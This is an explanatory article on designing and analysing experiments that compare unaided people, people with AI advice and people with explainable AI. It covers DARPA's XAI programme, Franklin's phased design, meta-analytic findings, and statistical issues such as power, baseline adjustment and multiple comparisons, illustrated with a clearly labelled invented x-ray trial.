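# Experiments comparing people alone, people with AI and people with explainable AI

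## The three conditions and the phases of the experiment

An explainable AI (XAI) system gives, along with its output, information meant to show why it produced that output. Researchers have proposed many ways to produce this information, often hoping that a doctor or an intelligence analyst who can see the reasons for a recommendation will make better use of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do. In the basic design, some participants work alone, some see the AI's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. Longer designs also measure participants before they get the tool and again after they lose it.

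AI advice is any output of an AI system that a person may accept or reject when making a decision. For example, a program trained on thousands of labelled chest x-rays might be given a new one and output "pneumonia, 87%". The doctor still makes the diagnosis. If she disagrees with the advice, she has little to judge it by, except perhaps a record of how often such answers are right. An explanation adds information about how the system reached this answer, or how it works in general, that she can check against the x-ray.

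### What the explanation can be

Feature importance, one of the most widely used kinds of explanation, gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. On an x-ray, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores usually appear as a heat map. For example, the base of the right lung might be red if the pixels there contributed most to the output "pneumonia". *WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to compute such scores. RISE covers random regions of the image and works out from the resulting outputs how much each region mattered. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. A heat map of one x-ray is a local explanation because it concerns a single output. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs, and might show that haziness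 in the lower lungs counts for more than anything else.

A counterfactual explanation gives the output that the model would have produced for a different input. For the same x-ray, it might read, "If this hazy area were clear, the output would be 'no pneumonia'." An example-based explanation shows the doctor an earlier x-ray that led to the same output, or a prototype, which is an image representing a typical case of pneumonia. The doctor then judges how closely the current x-ray resembles it.

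Written reasoning is the kind of explanation that most resembles what a colleague would offer, such as "There is dense shadowing in the right lower lobe and the heart is of normal size, which favours infection over heart failure." It is also the kind whose relation to the model's computation is least certain. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, includes a talk in which Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI treats an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached that conclusion. A doctor may be happy with such an argument, but she should know that it could be sound even if the system reached its answer another way.

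These types overlap. For example, concept-based explanations attribute an output to ideas that people already use, such as "fluid around the lung", rather than to pixels, as a heat map does.

### Three conditions and a benchmark

In the unaided condition, people do the task without any AI. In the AI condition, they see the AI's advice without an explanation, forming a human-AI team. In the XAI condition, they see the same advice with an explanation, forming a human-XAI team. Keeping the advice the same matters because if the explainable system were a better or worse classifier than the plain one, a difference between the two teams could come from the advice rather than the explanation.

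The AI-alone condition is a benchmark and has no participants. The researchers run the system on the test cases, count how many it gets right, and compare that figure with the people's results. This comparison requires the same metric throughout, and Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring the team with whatever metric one would use for the model or the user alone. In a diagnosis task, this is typically the share of correct answers.

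Developers can score an explanation cheaply without recruiting doctors. One of the central scores is fidelity, which the Dagstuhl seminar defined as the degree to which the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making. To check the fidelity of a heat map, developers can mask the patch it marks as most important, run the image through the model again, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the patch influenced the output; if not, the map is probably wrong about the model.

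Suppose the heat map passes the fidelity test. It may mark a patch of haze that the doctor had already noticed, in which case she makes the same diagnosis she would have made without it. Or it may mark a metal letter that one hospital puts in the corner of its films and that happened to coincide with pneumonia in the training images. One doctor looks at that map, realises that the advice is worthless for this patient and overrules it. A busier colleague takes the presence of a heat map as a sign of quality and follows the advice. The fidelity score is the same in all these cases because its calculation doesn't include how the doctor responds.

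Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, grant that an automatic measure would be convenient but insist that the test of an explanation is how it helps human users, which requires experiments with people. Technical scores are still useful as a first filter. The Dagstuhl participants wanted researchers to check that an explanation is mathematically sound before running a user study on it. This order seems right, because a study of an unfaithful heat map measures people's reactions to an inaccurate account of the model.

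Studies of explainable AI (XAI) have not always included human evaluation. *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Franklin, 2022) cites a 2019 review of 241 papers, of which 32% had no evaluation and 9% had only an algorithmic one. The remaining 59% included a user study, though often in a simple scenario. In 2025, Simone Stumpf told the Dagstuhl seminar that many XAI studies never involve human evaluation.

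User studies can also leave it unclear whether explanations help. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) describes them as the current gold standard, which researchers adopted rapidly and without clear guidelines, with chaotic results. A systematic review, *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), found that user studies often neglect to evaluate the explanatory part of the system. Such a study can report that people liked an explainable tool, or did well with it, without showing whether the explanation contributed. The AI condition lets researchers test this by comparing people who use the AI with and without explanations. Some of the results have been sobering. Leguy and colleagues judge that explanations do seem to help developers debug and validate models, but that the evidence that they help end users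 make decisions is mixed.

### DARPA's programme

Much of the vocabulary of these experiments comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA formulated its explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site that hosts the programme's software. Under DARPA's definition, an explainable AI system should give reasons for single outputs, describe its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

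Gunning (2016) listed the measures before the teams were chosen, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation to prospective bidders. They were user satisfaction, the user's mental model (a person's internal picture of how something works), task performance, and appropriate trust. Systems whose users could find and correct errors would earn "extra credit".

DARPA's conditions differ from the three above in that every participant has an AI system of some sort. Gunning and Aha list four conditions: the XAI system with its explanations switched off, the same system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations, and a control in which people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself. The control addresses a concern at the time that the most accurate models were the hardest to explain. For the same reason, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019),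 a literature review that sets out the programme's measurement concepts, calls for measuring the AI's own capability as well as that of the joint system, so that any loss of capability in the explainable version would be detected. Without a condition in which people work alone, these comparisons can show what explanations add to an AI system, but not whether people were better off with the system than without it.

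### Franklin's phases

Matija Franklin, a psychologist at University College London, added the missing group. His 2021 talk, *Evaluatory psychological framework for XAI explanations*, starts from DARPA's question about the psychological requirements for effective explanations and proposes five things an explanation might do for a person. It might give her lasting knowledge, increase her trust in the AI, be useful by making her more accurate, change her estimate of an event's probability, or change her mental model of the task, the wider domain or the AI. This list omits satisfaction, which came first on DARPA's list, and its main addition is lasting knowledge.

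The experiment compares human-XAI teams with human-AI teams and with people who have no AI, and it takes them through a sequence of phases.

| Phase | What participants do | What it is meant to reveal | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline phase | The task, without any tool | How good they are to begin with | Usefulness and knowledge, as the starting point for both |
| Test with the tool | The task, with whatever help their condition allows | Whether the help improves performance | Usefulness; also trust, where decisions line up with the advice |
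| Removal test | The task again, without the tool | What they have learned | Knowledge |
| Evaluation phase | Questions about the AI, about causes and effects, and about themselves | Trust, causal beliefs, and differences between people | Trust and mental model |

The aims and phases don't match exactly. To measure probability, one of the aims, people rate their confidence in their own predictions or the AI's on a sliding scale out of 100, but Franklin doesn't assign this rating to a phase. It would make sense to collect it for every case, in both the baseline phase and the test with the tool, because an estimate taken only at the end would have no earlier one to compare it with. Individual differences have a phase but aren't tied to an aim. Franklin included them because he wanted to use the results later to build a recommender system that predicts which explanation suits a given expert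 on a given task.

A more serious problem is that Franklin asks on the slide whether an explanation increases trust, whereas DARPA had asked for appropriate trust. DARPA's aim is better because an explanation that makes doctors more willing to follow a bad recommendation should count as a failure, but by Franklin's criterion it would count as a success.

The 2022 paper describes a concrete study based on the scheme but reports no data. Doctors look for pneumonia in x-ray images in four randomly formed groups: one without AI, one with an AI tool, one with the tool and local explanations, and one with the tool and global explanations. Two weeks later, they all repeat the task without the tool, a delay meant to weaken the influence of memory. Franklin cites a related conference paper from the same year, Franklin and Lagnado's *Human-AI Interaction Paradigm for Evaluating Explainable Artificial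 Intelligence*, for the more specific question of whether explanations in the test with the tool help people do better or mainly stop them from making mistakes.

The two sessions are based on a distinction from research on behaviour change. A nudge steers people by altering the setting in which they choose, without removing any options, while a boost builds a skill that they keep. Franklin suggests that local and concept-based explanations are closer to nudges, because they supply a little relevant information at the moment of decision, and that global and counterfactual ones are closer to boosts, because they can teach a doctor which factors matter or when the tool is likely to err. It is easy to see how this conjecture could be wrong. A doctor who has seen several hundred heat maps may well have learned where to look, and Franklin acknowledges that people can pick up patterns from an AI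 that explains nothing. The design can disprove the conjecture, because a pure nudge should stop working once the tool is gone.

### Towards designs that others can reuse

Franklin's scheme gives an order of events and a set of comparisons, but much less detail on exactly how to define each measure. By 2025 the lack of precise definitions had become a problem for the whole field. Dagstuhl Seminar 25142 was held from 30 March to 2 April 2025 to produce experiment designs that other researchers could reuse. There, Timo Speith presented a preliminary review of 160 publications that together proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI, many of them synonyms or near-synonyms. Nava Tintarev pointed out how few replications there were.

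In response, Stumpf and colleagues gave each criterion a definition, a source (the model or a human) and a type (objective or subjective). This separates concepts that are easily confused. For instance, perceived understanding is what users believe they understand, which a questionnaire can measure, while actual understanding is how accurate they are, which requires a test. The seminar also distinguished trust from reliance, which is acting on the AI's advice. By that definition, one of Franklin's two measures of trust, the agreement between the AI's suggestions and people's decisions, is a measure of reliance.

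Software may help reuse as much as definitions do. WebXAII, which Leguy and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers describe a whole protocol in a configuration file, from the first instructions to the final questionnaire, and repeat a stage as often as a multi-phase study requires. During the session, it displays only outputs and explanations that the researchers computed beforehand, so two groups can get exactly the same advice. Leguy and colleagues saw no clear movement towards standard protocols in the recent literature.

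### An invented trial

An invented trial, loosely modelled on Franklin's example, will illustrate the arithmetic of these experiments. Researchers randomly divide doctors into three groups. All the doctors read the same chest x-rays, for which the researchers know the correct answers, and decide whether each patient has pneumonia. The first group works unaided. The second sees an AI system's output, either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The third sees the same output with a heat map.

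In the test with the tool, these are the invented results:

| | X-rays diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| Unaided condition | 70% |
| AI condition | 78% |
| XAI condition | 80% |
| AI alone | 80% |

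## What each comparison measures

The assistance effect is performance in the AI condition minus performance in the unaided condition, which in the invented trial is 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points. The explanation effect is performance in the XAI condition minus performance in the AI condition, here 80 − 78 = 2 points. Added together, they always equal the gap between the XAI condition and the unaided condition, because the AI condition's score comes in once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

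(AI − unaided) + (XAI − AI) = XAI − unaided

(78 − 70) + (80 − 78) = 80 − 70 = 10 points

The doctors with heat maps beat the unaided doctors by 10 points, but 8 of those points come from the AI's output alone, which the doctors could have had without a heat map. If the researchers had left out the AI condition, they might well have reported that explanations raise diagnostic accuracy by 10 points. They could not have detected the mistake from the two remaining scores. Those scores would still have been 70% and 80% if doctors with the AI's output alone had scored 83%, in which case the heat map would have lowered accuracy by 3 points.

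### An early experiment with all three conditions

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran such a comparison in January 2020. They recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, and put 50 in each of six groups (three conditions for each of two tasks). In one task, people judged from census records whether a person earned more than a certain income. In the other, they judged from a defendant's record whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Everyone made 50 two-way choices and learned the right answer after each. The explanations were "anchors", short rules listing features that are enough to keep the AI's prediction the same even if the other features change.

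The average scores appear in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which pools the results of several experiments. The last two columns are differences between those scores.

| Task | Unaided | AI | XAI | Assistance effect | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | +6.0 | +3.0 |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% | +0.2 | −3.9 |

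To judge whether such gaps could be due to chance, researchers compute a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the conditions made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. On the income task, both groups with AI beat the unaided group (p < 0.01 without explanations and p < 0.001 with them), but the difference between the two AI groups was not significant (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the differences were significant. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the condition with AI but no explanations, it would have been reasonable, but wrong, to conclude that explainable AI improves decisions. On the income task, researchers who left out that condition would have reported a 9-point gain with p < 0.001.

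The effect of AI assistance also differed between the two tasks. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income, compared with 64% for people alone. On reoffending it was right about 69% of the time, so its advice could improve people's accuracy much less. Across both tasks, the best predictor of a participant's accuracy was the AI's accuracy on the cases that participant saw.

The explanation effect also depends on the cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with written explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when it came with an explanation and 69.9% when it didn't. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that may be due to chance. If both changes are real, explanations would add 0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3 = 3.3 points of accuracy when the AI is right on 80% of the cases, but only 1.2 points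 when it is right on half of them. Choosing test cases that are easy for the AI will therefore tend to make explanations look more helpful.

### Is the unaided condition really unaided?

Online participants in the unaided condition can now cheat by opening a chatbot in another tab, whereas in 2020 they had few ways to cheat. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) calls this problem "LLM pollution", after the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on, and reports that estimates of how common it is vary with the detection method.

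In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and flagged anyone who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged 8% of the people who took the basic version on Prolific, a recruitment site aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where Alufaisan and colleagues had found their participants. In a separate survey of researchers, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed LLM-generated ones, and presumably some of the others had missed them.

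It isn't clear how far this carries over to a diagnosis task. A chatbot saves a lot of typing on an open question, but much less when participants answer by clicking one of two buttons. Participants who cheat by using a chatbot also may not do better. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, perhaps because people who paste in their written answers also click carelessly.

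But if a hidden chatbot does help, it shrinks the assistance effect. Suppose a quarter of the unaided doctors in the invented trial secretly consult one, and it helps them as much as the trial's own tool would have. Their group then averages 72% instead of 70%, and the assistance effect falls from 8 points to 6. The explanation effect is still 2 points because that comparison doesn't include the unaided group. But the explanation effect does change if doctors in the AI condition ask a chatbot why this film might show pneumonia, because they then get a kind of explanation, which makes their condition more like the XAI condition.

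Measures to stop participants from using AI work imperfectly. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, they flagged nobody, down from four people in 50, but that drop could easily be luck. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, yet they still suspected at least 27.5% of that group of using AI, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. They advise recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI use. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but they may stop being comparable if researchers remove more flagged participants from one group than from another. It seems best to publish the result both with and without the flagged participants. With doctors, it is simpler to run the experiment in a supervised room.

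If most doctors already consult a general chatbot at work, a hospital may care more about whether a new tool improves on that practice than about whether it improves on using no AI. Researchers could test this by comparing doctors who use the tool with doctors who use whatever they normally use, but they should not label the second group "unaided".

### Does a confidence score belong to the advice?

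The AI in the invented trial outputs only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Many real systems also give a confidence score, such as 87%. If doctors in the XAI condition saw both this score and the heat map, while doctors in the AI condition saw neither, the 2-point explanation effect would be the combined effect of the two, and the heat map might have contributed none of it.

Researchers have not agreed on whether a confidence score belongs in the XAI condition or the AI condition. Schemmer and colleagues count it as an explanation. Of the eleven comparisons between XAI and AI conditions in their analysis, two test only a confidence score, and those two carry about a fifth of the weight. Haag's larger analysis of the same kind, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), allows the score in the AI condition, which is the control.

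Whether people see the AI's confidence along with its prediction might matter a good deal. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports that people decided more accurately when they saw well-calibrated uncertainty with each prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. (Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 87% of the predictions marked 87% are right.) *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found no gain in accuracy from showing confidence scores. The scores led people to trust the AI more when its confidence was higher, but the low-confidence cases were also hard for people, so they had no better answer of their own.

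The comparison is cleanest when the confidence score appears in both the AI and explainable AI conditions or in neither. If the finished product would display the score, showing it in both is better. A confidence score is easy to produce and quick to read, so a heat map that can't improve on it is probably not worth building.

### Does the explanation bring other things with it?

An explanation takes time to read, and some of its effect may come from the extra time people spend on each case. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by part of the team behind the 2020 experiment, 320 people made similar judgements with predictions from GPT-4o, a language model. Some saw only the prediction. The others also saw a written explanation, which appeared word by word so that they would read it rather than skip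 it, and they could answer only once the text was complete. They therefore had to spend longer on each case, which could have explained any gain in accuracy. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44).

Explanations can also take attention away from the case itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking test of a tool that recommends changes to a hospital's shift plan. With explanations on the screen, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they were supposed to be judging. The explanations didn't change how many recommendations participants accepted or how confident they were. By contrast, the short anchors in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment did not meaningfully slow people down.

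Whether the explanation effect should include these side effects depends on the question. For a hospital about to buy the tool, it should, because the extra seconds and divided attention will come with the heat map. A researcher testing whether the information in the heat map helps has to hold the rest constant. She can impose the same minimum viewing time in both conditions, or add a group that sees a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the decision.

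### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Since the experiments use different tasks, the analysis needs a common unit, usually the standardised mean difference (SMD). The SMD is the difference between two group means divided by their common standard deviation. If the doctors' scores in the invented trial had a standard deviation of 10 points, the assistance effect would be an SMD of 0.8 and the explanation effect an SMD of 0.2.

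Haag searched three databases, followed citations forwards and backwards, and included 27 articles containing 33 studies. Each study had to test feature importance, counterfactual or example-based explanations, include a control group with only AI advice or no support, and measure how often people chose correctly between two options. He excluded experiments in which the same people went through several conditions, because an earlier condition can influence a later one. He also excluded experiments that showed the explanation only after the decision or asked people to guess the model's output. His results therefore measure how accurately people decide while they can see the explanation, and don't show what they learn from it.

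These are the pooled SMDs from both meta-analyses, with 95% confidence intervals. A confidence interval is the range of possible true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| | Articles | XAI against unaided | XAI against AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit of explainable AI thus seems to come from the AI rather than the explanations. The difference between Haag's two figures, 0.43, is not an exact measure of the assistance effect, because the two columns come from partly different experiments, with 4,589 participants for his first figure and 7,706 for his second. The sum at the start of this section is exact only within a single trial.

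Results can vary widely around an average. The statistic I² estimates what share of the variation between results is not due to chance differences in who took part. Haag's I² is 86% for XAI against unaided work, which is very high, and 50% for XAI against AI. Removing five outlying results lowers the second figure to 15% but hardly changes the effect (0.10). Schemmer and colleagues report a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie. For XAI against AI, it runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so on their evidence, adding explanations to a new system could do considerable good or considerable harm.

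The quality of the experiments gives more cause for doubt. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for instance, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The explanation effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk, and the differences between these levels were significant (p = 0.02). The middle figure is unreliable, because its published interval of −0.04 to 0.25 includes zero and doesn't fit its p-value of 0.02. Only four studies were in the high-risk group, but without them the overall effect drops to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant. In the comparison with unaided work, the better studies found the larger effect, 0.62 against 0.37, though that difference could be chance.

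Haag found no sign that the type of explanation matters. Compared with AI advice alone, feature importance had an SMD of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature importance differed significantly from zero, but the three effects did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49). Haag suspects that the fit between the explanation and the task matters instead, which is plausible, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it.

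### How many participants an experiment needs

An explanation effect of 0.09 is very hard to detect in a single experiment. The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how far the observed difference between two groups typically strays from the true one. With n people in each group, it is √(2/n) standard deviations. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to clear that bar, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Researchers call this 80% the power of the experiment. So

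SMD = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.80² / SMD² ≈ 15.7 / SMD²

Reliably detecting an SMD of 0.52 requires about 58 people per group. An SMD of 0.09 requires about 1,940 per group, and the 0.05 found in the better studies Haag included requires about 6,280. An experiment with only an AI condition and an XAI condition would therefore need about 3,900 participants to detect 0.09 reliably, half as many as Haag could gather from the whole literature on that comparison.

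Alufaisan and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, and they deny that low statistical power explains their null result. That is fair for medium effects, but a comparison with 50 people per group has 80% power only for an SMD of 0.56 or more. If the true explanation effect on one of their tasks were 0.09, the comparison would be significant about 7% of the time, barely more often than if explanations had no effect. Even detecting the 3-point gain on the income task, an SMD of 0.28 in Schemmer and colleagues' calculation, with 80% power would require 200 people per group.

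So a non-significant result from a small study doesn't show that explanations are useless. If the invented trial had 50 doctors in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be 2 points, and the confidence interval for the 2-point explanation effect would run from about −2 to 6. The heat map might be slightly harmful, or it might help nearly as much as the AI's advice does. To claim that it makes no practical difference, the researchers would need an interval narrow enough to rule out any gain worth having. Estimating the effect to within a point either way would take about 770 doctors per group.

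The two meta-analyses illustrate this at a larger scale. Schemmer and colleagues reported no effect of explanations over AI advice alone, and Haag reported a small positive one, but their estimates are almost the same (0.07 and 0.09). Haag had more data and therefore a narrower confidence interval. A statistically significant effect can still be unimportant. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is less than one extra correct diagnosis in a hundred.

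A related error is to compare p-values instead of groups. With 13 doctors per group, the XAI group's 10-point lead over the unaided group would be significant, and the AI group's 8-point lead would just miss significance. But the XAI and AI groups would still differ by 2 points, with a standard error of almost 4, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI helps doctors only if it comes with explanations.

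### Comparing many tools

Franklin suggests comparing several explanation tools in one experiment. This is efficient, since they can all share the same AI condition, but each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If ten tools all have no effect and the researchers test each against the AI condition at the 5% level, the probability of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the tests are independent. Sharing one AI condition makes the probability lower than that, but still well above 5%. Measuring speed, confidence and trust as well as accuracy adds more chances of a false positive.

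The usual remedy is a stricter significance threshold. Xu and Malkin used the Šidák correction, which keeps the overall chance of any false positive at 5%. With ten comparisons, each p-value must then be below about 0.005, and each group needs about 70% more people to keep 80% power. Alufaisan and colleagues used Tukey's test, which makes a similar adjustment when researchers compare every pair of groups.

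A stricter threshold doesn't correct the overestimate that comes from reporting the best tool's score. Suppose ten tools have no effect and researchers test each one with 50 doctors, with the same standard deviation as before. On average, the highest-scoring of the ten groups will still beat the AI condition by about 2 points, which is the size of the explanation effect in the invented trial. Researchers should retest the best tool alone against the AI condition, with new participants, before concluding that it works.

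## The baseline phase

The baseline phase is mainly meant to measure how well people do the task before they get the tool. But researchers also tend to use this phase to teach the task, screen out people who can't do it, and find out how hard the test cases should be. A single set of cases can't serve all four purposes well.

### Teaching, screening and measuring

A baseline phase should measure people's skill without changing it, but it can also teach them. Suppose instead that the doctors in the invented trial have never used the viewing software, and they get 64% of the first baseline x-rays right but 70% of the last ones. Their baseline average of 67% is then lower than their skill at the start of the test, so they will do 3 points better in the test even if the tool is useless. Comparisons between conditions are still valid, because the unaided doctors improve by the same 3 points. But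 researchers who only compared each doctor's test score with her own baseline would mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the tool.

The remedy is to teach the task with different cases from those used to measure skill. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave people six very easy puzzles to learn the procedure, then 48 harder ones to measure their skill, and then 90 test puzzles. On some tasks the problem hardly arises. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 120 judgements about strangers' incomes in three blocks of 40. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, even though half the participants were told the right answer after each judgement.

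Screening can exclude many recruits. In *SketchXplain* (2026), which tested explanations of an image classifier, only 176 of 466 recruits passed the screening test. *CoAX* (2026) kept 335 participants and excluded 165 for failing comprehension questions. A strict screen ensures that participants can read the explanations, but the results then apply only to people who can, and a hospital can't exclude doctors who would fail the screen.

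Screening after random assignment is riskier. If the screen includes questions about heat maps, only the XAI group has to answer them, so that group may lose more of its weak members. In the invented trial, with a standard deviation of 10 points, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of a group raises its average by about 2 points, as much as the explanation effect itself. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by giving everyone the comprehension check before assigning them to conditions.

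It is best to set the difficulty of the test cases in a pilot study with other people. Difficulty matters because it can affect whether people or the AI do better alone, which *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis, found to be the strongest predictor of whether AI improves people's performance. If researchers instead choose the test cases after looking at the participants' own baseline results, they have to pause the experiment to do so, and they may be tempted to choose cases that suit their tool.

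### Adjusting for a lucky start

Random assignment gives every group the same expected skill, but the groups in any one experiment can still differ. With 50 doctors per group, where the standard error is again 2 points, one group will start at least 2 points ahead of the other about a third of the time.

Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, recommend correcting for this with an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which fits the following equation to the data:

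test score = intercept + b × baseline score + condition effect

Here b is the average difference in test score between two people in the same condition whose baseline scores differ by one point. The adjusted explanation effect is the raw difference in test score between the groups minus b times their difference in baseline score.

Suppose that in another variant of the invented trial, the XAI group happens to start 2 points ahead:

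| | Baseline | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI condition | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| XAI condition | 72% | 80% | 8 points |

The raw explanation effect is still 2 points. If b is 0.6, the adjusted effect is 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 points, so more than half of the heat map's apparent benefit came from chance differences between the groups.

Comparing the groups' gains amounts to setting b to 1, which is usually too high. A baseline score is partly skill and partly luck, such as a few correct guesses, and the luck doesn't carry over to the test. A group that starts 2 points ahead should therefore finish less than 2 points ahead if the conditions are equally good, so the equal gains here don't show that the heat map did nothing. Comparing gains can also overstate the heat map's effect. If the XAI group had started 2 points behind and still scored 80%, comparing gains would give an explanation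 effect of 4 points, while the adjusted figure would be 3.2.

It is better to commit to the baseline adjustment before collecting data than to adjust only if the groups differ significantly at baseline, as some researchers do. Significance is a poor basis for the decision because, after proper random assignment, any baseline difference is due to chance, and the p-value doesn't measure how much the difference matters. In the example, p would be about 0.32 with 50 doctors per group, yet the gap accounts for 60% of the raw effect. Moreau, Kirk and Waldie (2016), in *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions*, likewise warn that gaps too small to be significant can still distort the outcome.

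### How much precision a baseline buys

Adjustment is worthwhile even when the groups start out equal. Doctors' test scores vary partly because some doctors were better to begin with, and the baseline accounts for some of that variation. If ρ is the correlation between baseline and test scores, adjustment multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 − ρ². Comparing gains multiplies it by 2(1 − ρ), provided that scores are equally spread out in both phases. (In that case b equals ρ.)

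| Correlation between baseline and test | Variance when comparing gains | Variance with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 36% |

The percentages are relative to an analysis that ignores the baseline. When the correlation is below 0.5, comparing gains is worse than ignoring the baseline, because it adds the luck in one score to the luck in the other.

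The required sample shrinks in the same proportion. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the usual formula for the number of people per group, multiplied by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.6, detecting an SMD of 0.09 takes about 1,240 people per group instead of 1,940. The experiment is still very large, but the money saved by recruiting 1,400 fewer people across two groups will normally cover the cost of the extra session time.

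Adjusting for the baseline score loses little precision. Senn, König and Posch (2026), in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, separate the loss into two parts. Estimating one more number adds 0.7% to the relevant variance in a trial with only 20 people, and imbalance between the groups adds a further penalty. In the example with a 2-point gap and 50 doctors per group, that penalty is about 1% by their formula. Researchers can reduce it by stratifying, which means dividing people into high and low scorers at baseline and randomising within each half. Senn and colleagues recommend including the exact baseline score in the analysis whether or not researchers stratify.

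All this depends on a baseline long enough to reflect skill. Suppose doctors average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their underlying skill doesn't change. To get a correlation of 0.6 between baseline and test scores, researchers need about 50 x-rays in each phase. If they shortened the baseline to six x-rays and kept 50 in the test, the correlation would be about 0.3, and adjusting for baseline scores would reduce the required sample by only 9%.

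Skill without AI is also an imperfect predictor of skill with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes Riedl and Weidmann's finding that the ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with AI are statistically distinct. For example, if all the doctors reading x-rays copied the AI, their test scores would be identical regardless of their baseline skill. The equation above uses the same b for every condition, which seems reasonable when both groups see the AI's advice, but less so when one group is unaided. In that case, researchers should check whether b differs between the groups and, if it does, report the effect of assistance at several levels of baseline skill.

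### Ceilings and low scorers

If the baseline x-rays are so easy that most doctors get at least 95% right, scores bunch together at the top. The phase then can't distinguish good doctors from excellent ones, and baseline scores correlate less with test scores. A test that is too easy is a worse problem because it limits how much scores can improve. A doctor who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, while one who starts at 60% can gain 40, so the tool may seem to help weaker doctors more even if it gives both equally useful information. McIntosh and colleagues chose puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which leaves room for scores to rise or fall.

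Weak doctors may also improve without any help, through regression to the mean. People who score unusually low on a test are, on average, unlucky as well as less skilled, and on a second test their luck is average. Suppose researchers select the lowest-scoring quarter of doctors for extra support. If scores have a mean of 70%, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.6 between the two tests, this quarter averages about 57% at baseline. Even if the support had no effect, their expected average on an equally difficult second test would be 70 − 0.6 × 13, or about 62%, an improvement of 5 points.

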